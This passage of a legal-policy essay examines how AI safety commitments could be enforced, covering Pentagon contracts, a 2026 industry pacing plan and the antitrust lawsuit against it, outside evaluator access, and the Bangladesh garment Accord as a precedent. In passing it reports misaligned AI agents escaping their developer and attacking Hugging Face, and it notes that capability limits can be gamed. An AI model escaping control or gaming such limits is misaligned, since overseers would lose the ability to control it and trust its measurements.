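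*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is a closer precedent. Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished those rules. The banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable" laws, which Howard and Versweyveld say included future laws. They rightly conclude that an agency cannot contract away Congress's power to legislate. But the banks still won, because the government had taken on the risk that the rules would change and so owed damages. A clear enough clause could therefore oblige the department to pay OpenAI if a change in the law removed a safety limit. The amount might be tiny, since OpenAI would lose little money if the military used its model more freely.

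OpenAI's best textual argument is that the contract gives the directive's date. A court might infer that the parties meant the 2023 version, and might read the testing requirement as a contractual duty. Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence merely describes existing policy. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would only require testing, because the 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the tests.

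In early March, after criticism of the deal, Altman announced an additional term under which the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is closer to an outright ban, but the new term also begins by referring to applicable law, and OpenAI would have to prove intent. The wording on weapons did not change.

A safer clause would not refer to the law. It would say, for instance, that the department will not use the model to attack a target unless a person has approved the attack. The department refused to accept a similar limit from Anthropic. OpenAI may have got an agreement because its weapons clause lets the department change the rule.

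### Who should set the limits?

A developer usually knows better than its customers how its model fails. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military operations. The kind of error that is a nuisance in a chatbot's essay can kill people when a model is choosing a target. Suppliers in most trades may also decline a sale they think dangerous or wrong, but that right means little if the government can punish them for using it.

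The government's case is based on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a software company's board. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their equipment will work. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could phone the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. That arrangement would work poorly in a battle. If each supplier wrote its own rules, officers would have to plan around all of them.

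In the closing paragraph of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas called two dangers "deeply sobering": a model that shuts down in the middle of an operation, and one that picks the wrong people to kill. He left the choice between them to the president and the secretary. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the closing paragraph.

These arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. Anthropic can refuse to sell for certain uses, and the department can buy from someone else. Lin called the department's freedom to choose its supplier undisputed. It is harder to say whether the department may also stop its contractors from using Claude. It has a legitimate interest in doing so where Claude is part of a weapon or an intelligence system, because cancelling its own agreement would not remove Claude from a contractor's product. But Lin found that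 Michael's memo never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already appeared to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

The government's later conduct also makes the danger look smaller. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying the model.

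### When the customer is a state

A private customer that dislikes a usage policy can negotiate or switch suppliers, but a state can also blacklist the supplier, threaten to requisition its product, restrict its exports or change the law the contract refers to. Anthropic could afford to resist. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Resisting would be much harder for a small developer that sells mainly to defence contractors.

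US states have overridden suppliers' restrictions before. Drug companies have tried for years to keep their products out of American executions by restricting who may sell them. In 2017 the distributor McKesson sued Arkansas, accusing it of buying a muscle relaxant under false pretences. A judge barred the state from using the drug, but the state's supreme court lifted the order the next day, and Arkansas executed four men within about a week.

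The D.C. Circuit's ruling also penalises the most effective way to enforce a usage policy, which is to train the model to refuse a task. Such training works even when the developer cannot see what the customer is doing, but the majority counted it as manipulation. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer", which could also count as manipulation. The department accepted that layer and has no present reason to object to it, but a later secretary might object.

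Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, but a developer could ask for an independent auditor with a security clearance to check how the military uses its model. The auditor could report a breach without revealing secret operations to the company. The department would have to agree to this, and the developer would still have no good remedy for a breach.

Under the law of many countries, a foreign government that buys software cannot claim immunity from a lawsuit over the purchase, but a developer that wins the lawsuit will find it very difficult to seize the government's military property.

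A developer's bargaining power depends most on whether the state can buy something similar elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the department would have to accept them, do without the best models or compel someone to supply one. But developers could break antitrust law if they agreed with each other to insist on common terms.

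## The 2026 proposal to slow development together, and antitrust law

Anthropic defended dropping its pause rule in February 2026 by arguing that pausing alone made little sense. A contract among the leading developers would remove that objection and avoid several weaknesses of the promises described so far. Each developer's promise would be consideration for the others'. Each would also have a reason to sue, because a rival that broke the pause could take its customers, and that loss is far easier to prove than a charity's. But antitrust law is strictest about contracts like this, in which competitors agree to hold back their products. Courts will not enforce a contract that violates antitrust law.

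### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early design. Under this design, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. The developers study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet set safety thresholds. For example, if one company's new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, its rivals would also pause work on models likely to gain the same ability.

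Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

A shared auditor would make it harder for a developer to hide a failed test. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law. The antitrust problem is worst where developers sign an agreement, with or without a shared auditor. It is smaller where a developer decides to pause truly independently, because there is no agreement, or where a statute requires the pause.

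### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Three years later, the head of a frontier developer asked the industry to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

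The plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did.

The agreement among developers is the legally difficult part. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes two forms it could take. Developers could set capability checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass specified alignment tests before further development. Or they could limit inputs to progress, such as computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei knew of the antitrust problem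 and asked the US government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Three rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported.

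### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

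The plaintiffs accept that safety may require slower development, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They give up little by conceding this, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961.

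To win damages, the plaintiffs must prove that

- the companies made an agreement,
- the agreement restrained trade unreasonably, and
- they suffered a loss of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent.

An agreement may be the hardest thing for the plaintiffs to show. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Executives' praise for the same essay on the same day does not clearly show that they agreed to anything. The plaintiffs therefore trace the coordination back to July, when the leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A remark by OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, may help them more. He said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (The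 Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This suggests private talks, though the companies could have discussed security flaws without mentioning the pace of development.

The loss is also hard to show. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and autumn after its own agents had escaped, so it can argue that it would have paused anyway. And nobody knows how good this winter's chatbots would have been without the pause.

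Even a weak claim can deter a developer, because American law triples antitrust damages. Suppose 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a court found that a slowdown had cut the value of their subscriptions by 5 per cent for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies, and that company could not make the others contribute.

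In the latest reported ruling, in mid-November, the judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling is procedural and does not indicate whether the judge thinks there was an agreement.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans "every" contract in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal *per se*, which means the claimant need not show that they harmed the market and the companies cannot defend them by pointing to a good purpose. For most others, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

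Holland & Knight considers this classification decisive for a pacing agreement. If a court sees the agreement as a bare limit on output, safety arguments are unlikely to save it. The firm says a court would look much more favorably on a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, than on a promise to slow down collectively.

The precedents are discouraging. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already chosen competition. In 1990 the Court ruled against a boycott by Washington lawyers who wanted higher fees for defending the poor, although better pay might well have improved their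 clients' defence.

Agreements to slow down research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled that year. The alleged restraint was similar in form to a joint slowdown by AI developers, although the carmakers were delaying a safety improvement and AI developers would be delaying a possible danger.

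Courts usually reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreement they know well, and no court has judged a pause in AI development, so developers could argue that the rule shouldn't apply. A shared safety test might even help competition, since customers buy more readily when they trust a product. However, this supports shared testing better than it supports pacing. The main argument for pacing is that competition makes developers go too fast, which is very close to what the engineers argued in 1978. A court applying the rule of reason would also look mainly for benefits to competition, so preventing a cyberattack on a hospital might count for little.

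The table gives the likely treatment of different arrangements in the United States.

| What the developers do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each sets its own pace and publishes its policy | Low, unless there is evidence of a deal |
| Share details of attacks, flaws and incidents | Low |
| Fund safety research or design tests together | Low to moderate, under the rule of reason |
| Adopt a common test, with each deciding what to do after a failure | Moderate |
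| Agree that all will pause if one model fails | High |
| Agree on a limit for computing power, capability or release dates | Highest, and possibly illegal per se |

### Ways to coordinate lawfully

Private bodies have long written safety standards for things like wiring and boilers, often with competing companies taking part. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court upheld their liability. The Court accepted that standards can benefit consumers if they are based on expert judgment and set through procedures that prevent companies with a stake in the outcome from biasing them. An AI standard would therefore carry less antitrust risk if it were set by a body that included independent experts and small developers than if it were set by four market leaders.

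The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face only single damages. But the act is meant for joint research, and a pacing agreement would have companies do less research.

The government could also issue guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A group of developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan.

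Officials of both parties prefer these tools to an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collected their views. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who led the agency under President Biden, argued existing law was enough. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's post, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance.

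These answers are convincing for sharing information and designing tests, but less so for slowing development together. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the speed of development. Guidance and business-review letters also bind only the agencies' own enforcement decisions. A judge may find them persuasive, but they would not have stopped four subscribers from suing.

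Only a statute can give developers full protection from antitrust liability. Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (October 2026) that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. Smaller rivals fear that the leaders would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". An exemption could meet much of this objection if it expired after a few years, covered only agreements a public agency had approved, and excluded any agreement on prices or customers.

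A narrower exemption already exists in the Defense Production Act, the law the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general would have to find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used the exemption in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It looks like the quickest lawful route to a pause in the United States, but the president would have to support it, and in September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

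The White House accord of 29 September gives no such protection. Its signatories are to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is lawful if they keep to safety, but the text provides for no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI's ability to improve itself. A statutory limit would also bind developers that do not want to pause, and developers would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it.

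### European and English law

An American exemption would not protect developers from competition law abroad. EU competition law applies to agreements that affect competition in the EU, wherever the companies signed them, and British law is similar. Both make an unlawful agreement void and allow fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Europe also treats more kinds of conduct as coordination. *England & Wales & Windfalls* explains that under British law, even one company's public announcement can form part of a "concerted practice" if it reduces rivals' uncertainty about what that company will do. The exchange of 12 September might therefore be easier to challenge in London than in California, where the subscribers have to prove an agreement.

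*England & Wales & Windfalls* applies this rule to the Windfall Clause, which each developer would sign with a charity, not with its rivals. If signatories advertised the clause and urged others to join, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, might still treat the whole movement as a concerted practice, because developers that expect to give profits away have less to invest in competing. Bridge considers this unlikely, though a successful developer might welcome such a finding because it would free the developer from the contract. The developer in the earlier example owed $488 billion for a single year. If its turnover were $8 trillion, the maximum fine would be $800 billion, less than two years' payments.

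Bridge advises developers not to publicise the clause loudly and to ask the CMA for a free, non-binding opinion. A safety contract needs to be public, but a developer could publish the text without urging its rivals to sign.

Europe does offer an exemption that companies can claim without a special statute. Under EU and British law, a restrictive agreement is lawful if

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress,
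- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit,
- every restriction in it is indispensable, and
- it does not eliminate competition.

In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission accepted such an argument from washing-machine manufacturers that had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefit to society was several times the extra cost. A ban on releasing models that fail a safety test would be similar, because both remove the worst products and leave the rest to compete.

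A general slowdown would be harder to defend. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Developers would also have to show that slower progress benefits consumers, and avoiding a catastrophe of unknown probability is much harder to value than a lower electricity bill. *England & Wales & Windfalls* adds that the CMA has defined economic progress narrowly, excluding even improvements in public health.

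### Promises to outside evaluators

A developer avoids most of these problems if it makes its promise to someone who is not a competitor. In autumn 2026, two sets of agreements gave outside evaluators a contractual right of access to frontier developers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access comparable to that of its own risk teams. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's published terms are the most detailed of the four.

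| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office, company hardware and internal systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
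| Contact with employees | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance, and Apollo must involve it before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but what employees reveal needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
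| Right to object to redactions | METR can publicly say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

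OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. thezvi reached this conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while praising the choice of evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

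Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Some control is reasonable, since a careless evaluator could leak trade secrets or model weights. Choosing which employees an evaluator may question is harder to justify, because the company may want to keep the evaluator away from the most useful witness.

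Redaction can also take away much of the value of a right to publish. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to criticise Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, but readers cannot check the estimate. It would help if such a contract also appointed an independent arbitrator who could see the redacted passages and rule on them within days.

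If Anthropic shut METR out, METR would have little financial loss to claim, and a court might hesitate to force the two to work together. METR's main recourse would be to publicize the exclusion. The announced terms also do not let an evaluator stop a release. A developer could add that right, for instance by promising METR not to release a model until METR had finished testing it. Such a promise would raise few antitrust problems, but it would not bind the developer's rivals.

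Several developers could each make the same promise to the same evaluator, an arrangement close to Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor. Each company would have to be willing to sign whether or not the others did. If they signed only because the evaluator assured them that their rivals would too, a court could infer an agreement among the companies, which American lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The evaluator would also have to avoid passing one company's plans to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic wanted this separation to protect its secrets, but it also reduces the antitrust risk now that METR works at OpenAI too.

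### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

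A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each word or fragment) that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit would therefore be a minimum score that no developer could go below without proving its safeguards. Evaluators could calculate the score cheaply, and nobody would have to argue about what "most economically valuable work" means, as Microsoft and OpenAI might have done.

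Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A developer could keep its model's text prediction just short of the limit and use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking.

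Kaplan's essay also gives evidence that better algorithms can make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would not have prevented their training.

OpenAI's limits would also need more legal protection than the safety talks that Altman thought needed no exemption. It is probably legal for developers to design a better measure together and publish their scores, as both companies have begun to do. But a promise not to exceed a certain score would limit the quality of what they sell. That promise would have a better chance in court if an independent body set the limits and judged the safeguards, but the developers would still be wise to get a statute or a Defense Production Act agreement before signing.

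## Binding agreements in the garment, oil and biotechnology industries

Competing companies in other industries have signed contracts that bind them to safety or compensation duties, in most cases because they feared something worse if they didn't. Clothing brands accepted legal duties over the safety of factories they did not own. Tanker owners and oil companies agreed to pay for spills, and seed companies agreed to repair ecological damage from genetically modified crops. These contracts carry less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown of AI because none of them limits how much the companies may sell or how fast they may improve their products.

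### How clothing brands came to sign

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Brands and trade unions finished the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) less than three weeks later. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) reports that 67 companies had signed by 4 July. More than 200 eventually signed.

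They could move this fast because unions and labour-rights groups had drafted a similar memorandum the year before. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) explained that a brand that broke the memorandum would face international arbitration, and that the award could be enforced in the brand's home country. PVH, the owner of Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in 2012, but the memorandum needed four companies to take effect. Gap took part in the talks, then chose its own voluntary programme. The memorandum was still short of four signatories after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 110 workers in November 2012.

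A deadly accident was therefore not enough by itself. Rana Plaza killed about ten times as many people as Tazreen, and reporters found European labels in the rubble as the disaster drew worldwide attention. Even then, Walmart and Gap, two of the largest buyers, were not among the early signatories, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*. They helped set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no union as a party.

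### What the brands promised

The Accord was a contract between the brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, together with several Bangladeshi unions. The factories did not sign it. Each brand promised the unions that it would use its power as a customer to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs.

*The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes how each brand sorted its suppliers into three tiers. The first tier made at least 30 per cent of what the brand bought in Bangladesh and had to accept inspections, repairs and fire-safety training. The first two tiers together made at least 65 per cent, and second-tier factories had to accept inspections and repairs. The third tier, factories with occasional or small orders, got only a limited inspection for high risks.

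A steering committee chose an independent safety inspector. The committee had equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO). When inspectors found a cracked column or a missing fire door, the factory received a repair plan with deadlines. Article 12 obliged the brand to require the factory to make the repairs. If the factory had to close during the work, the brand had to ensure that workers kept their jobs and regular income for up to six months. A factory that refused to co-operate would eventually lose the brand's business.

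A factory with thin margins might be unable to pay for sprinklers and other repairs. Article 22 therefore obliged brands to negotiate commercial terms that made it financially feasible for factories to keep their buildings safe and pay for the repairs. A brand could do this by paying higher prices, lending money or paying for the work itself. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year towards running the programme, depending on how much it bought from Bangladesh.

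The committee published inspection reports for every factory, so workers could look up the hazards in their own building, but it kept secret which brand bought from which factory.

### The two arbitrations

A union that thought a brand had broken the Accord first had to take its complaint to the steering committee, which was supposed to decide by majority vote within 21 days. Either side could then appeal to arbitration. IndustriALL and UNI used this procedure against two global fashion brands and began arbitrations on 8 July and 11 October 2016. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not made the repairs affordable.

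According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the unions asked the tribunal to declare the first brand in breach and to order it to pay

- the cost of repairs into escrow, an account held by a neutral third party,
- hazard pay for the workers, and
- interest and the costs of the case.

They sought similar orders against the second brand. Both brands strongly denied breaking the Accord and argued that the tribunal should not hear the claims. The contract allowed an appeal against a *decision* of the steering committee, and the committee had not reached one on the merits. In the second case, the committee's three union members had found the complaint justified, but its three brand members had not.

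The tribunal rejected this objection on 4 September 2017. It found nothing in the contract that required a detailed written decision, and thought the 21-day limit suggested that none was needed. The committee had done enough by investigating both complaints, questioning the brands and recording the outcome in writing. If the objection had succeeded, the brands' representatives could have blocked any future case by voting together. A safety agreement for AI should state what happens after a tied vote.

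The arbitration clause also did not say where the arbitration would have its legal seat, which country's law governed the Accord or who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the parties could not agree. The brands said these defects might make the clause unworkable, but agreed to a tribunal for these disputes only. The parties chose The Hague as the seat and asked the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body there, to administer the cases. The unions argued that Dutch law governed the Accord and the brands argued for Bangladeshi law, but the cases ended before the tribunal had to choose. A brand determined to obstruct the process could have caused much more trouble, so the parties to the next version of the Accord, in 2018, named The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and Dutch law in the text.

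Confidentiality was the other preliminary dispute. The brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret, because disclosure could damage their reputations. The unions wanted to publish the brands' names and the case documents. The tribunal noted that the public had a genuine interest in the Accord, which covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers, but that the Accord itself protected some information about brands. It allowed basic facts about the cases to be made public but ordered that the brands' names stay secret. The parties then agreed on a process for publishing redacted orders.

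This was more openness than commercial arbitration usually allows, but keeping the brands' names secret deprived the unions of one of their best means of pressure, because shoppers did not know which brands to avoid.

The tribunal next had to plan for claims involving hundreds of factories. The unions proposed that it fix a total sum for the escrow account, from which factories and workers could later draw. Levine and Ambast report that the tribunal asked both sides how it should calculate compensation, but declined to take submissions on the amount until it had decided whether the brands were liable.

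According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the first brand settled on 15 December 2017 and the second by 18 January 2018, two months before the scheduled hearing. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, after the brands had met their obligations.

The first brand's payment is secret. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Repairs at more than 150 factories received $2 million, or roughly $13,000 per factory, and a union fund for workers in supply chains received $300,000. These are small sums for a multinational clothing company. But the claim had an effect before anyone paid. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs. A year later, one supplier's repairs had gone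 from about 50 per cent complete to more than 90 per cent, though many others were still near 50.

The cases give only limited evidence that a tribunal will enforce a safety contract, because no arbitrator has ruled that a brand broke the Accord. But they show that unions in Switzerland could force two multinationals to answer for conditions in factories in Bangladesh, and that both companies preferred to pay rather than go to a hearing. Covington & Burling, a large American law firm, represented the unions for free, and a small charity suing an AI developer might not get such help. Forming the tribunal alone took almost seven months after the first claim, which is tolerable for a slow programme of repairs but too long to stop a model's release.

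### Rules for the next arbitration

Lawyers who wanted more cases of this kind found that ordinary arbitration rules suited them poorly. A group led by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, drafted the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration and published them in December 2019. The Hague Rules are based on the general rules that governed the Accord cases, but make openness the default, help tribunals handle claims by many people and allow measures to protect witnesses. An emergency arbitrator can also order temporary measures before the full tribunal is formed.

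That last feature would matter most for AI. If a developer planned to release an untested model on Friday, a charity with a contract under the Hague Rules could ask for an emergency order that week. The Rules apply only to parties that agree to them, so a safety contract would have to include them from the start. Parties can adopt them for disputes unrelated to human rights.

### Did the Accord make factories safer?

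By January 2018 Accord inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 fire, electrical and structural hazards. According to IndustriALL, factories had fixed 83 per cent of the hazards from the first round of inspections. But only 500 factories, fewer than three in ten, had completed at least 90 per cent of their repairs, with less than four months left before the first Accord expired.

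Croucher, Houssart and colleagues (2018) argue in *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* that the Accord's legal force was the crucial component of its success, and that the model should be extended to other countries and industries. The legal force clearly helped in the two arbitrations. Its contribution elsewhere is less clear, because the rival Alliance, which unions could not enforce, reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. Both schemes reported their own results, the Alliance had fewer factories to deal with, and its members may have tried harder because the Accord was setting a standard alongside it. But both schemes cut off factories that lagged behind, and the comparison suggests that regular inspection and the threat of losing customers accounted for much of the progress on repairs.

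The Accord also left out some dangers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the programme, and killed 13 people. Accord inspectors had checked the building for structural, fire and electrical hazards, but boilers were outside their remit. The programme added them later. A contract that lists the dangers to test for can miss others, and this problem is likely to be worse for AI models, whose dangerous abilities can surprise even their developers.

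Factory owners complained that brands demanded expensive repairs while pressing for lower prices. The unions' claims under Article 22 were partly about the same problem. Owners also resented foreign inspectors who could end their exports. Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office in 2018, in a case that began with a factory the programme had cut off. After a negotiated transition, a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners hold a third of the seats on its board, with brands and unions sharing the rest, so owners now help oversee the inspection of their own factories.

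The host country thus took over the inspections, but it could not cancel the brands' promises to the unions, which the parties had by then placed under Dutch law. Successor agreements have continued those promises. In September 2026 the International Accord announced that 300 brands from 26 countries had signed the current version, more than ever before. They buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. In Bangladesh, average progress on repairs was 81 per cent at the end of August, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026). This is not directly comparable with the 2018 figure, since inspectors have by now recorded almost 294,000 problems. Hundreds of factories still have unrepaired hazards. The separate agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026 unless the parties renew it.

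Brands can leave a binding agreement when it expires. When the Pakistan programme was due for renewal at the start of 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, said they would not, according to IndustriALL (2026). In FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026), campaigners pointed to suppliers of both companies where inspectors had found lockable gates that could trap workers in a fire. The unions could protest but not sue, because the two companies' obligations had ended. A contract for AI would need either a long term or a rule that a developer's duties towards models already in development continue after it leaves.

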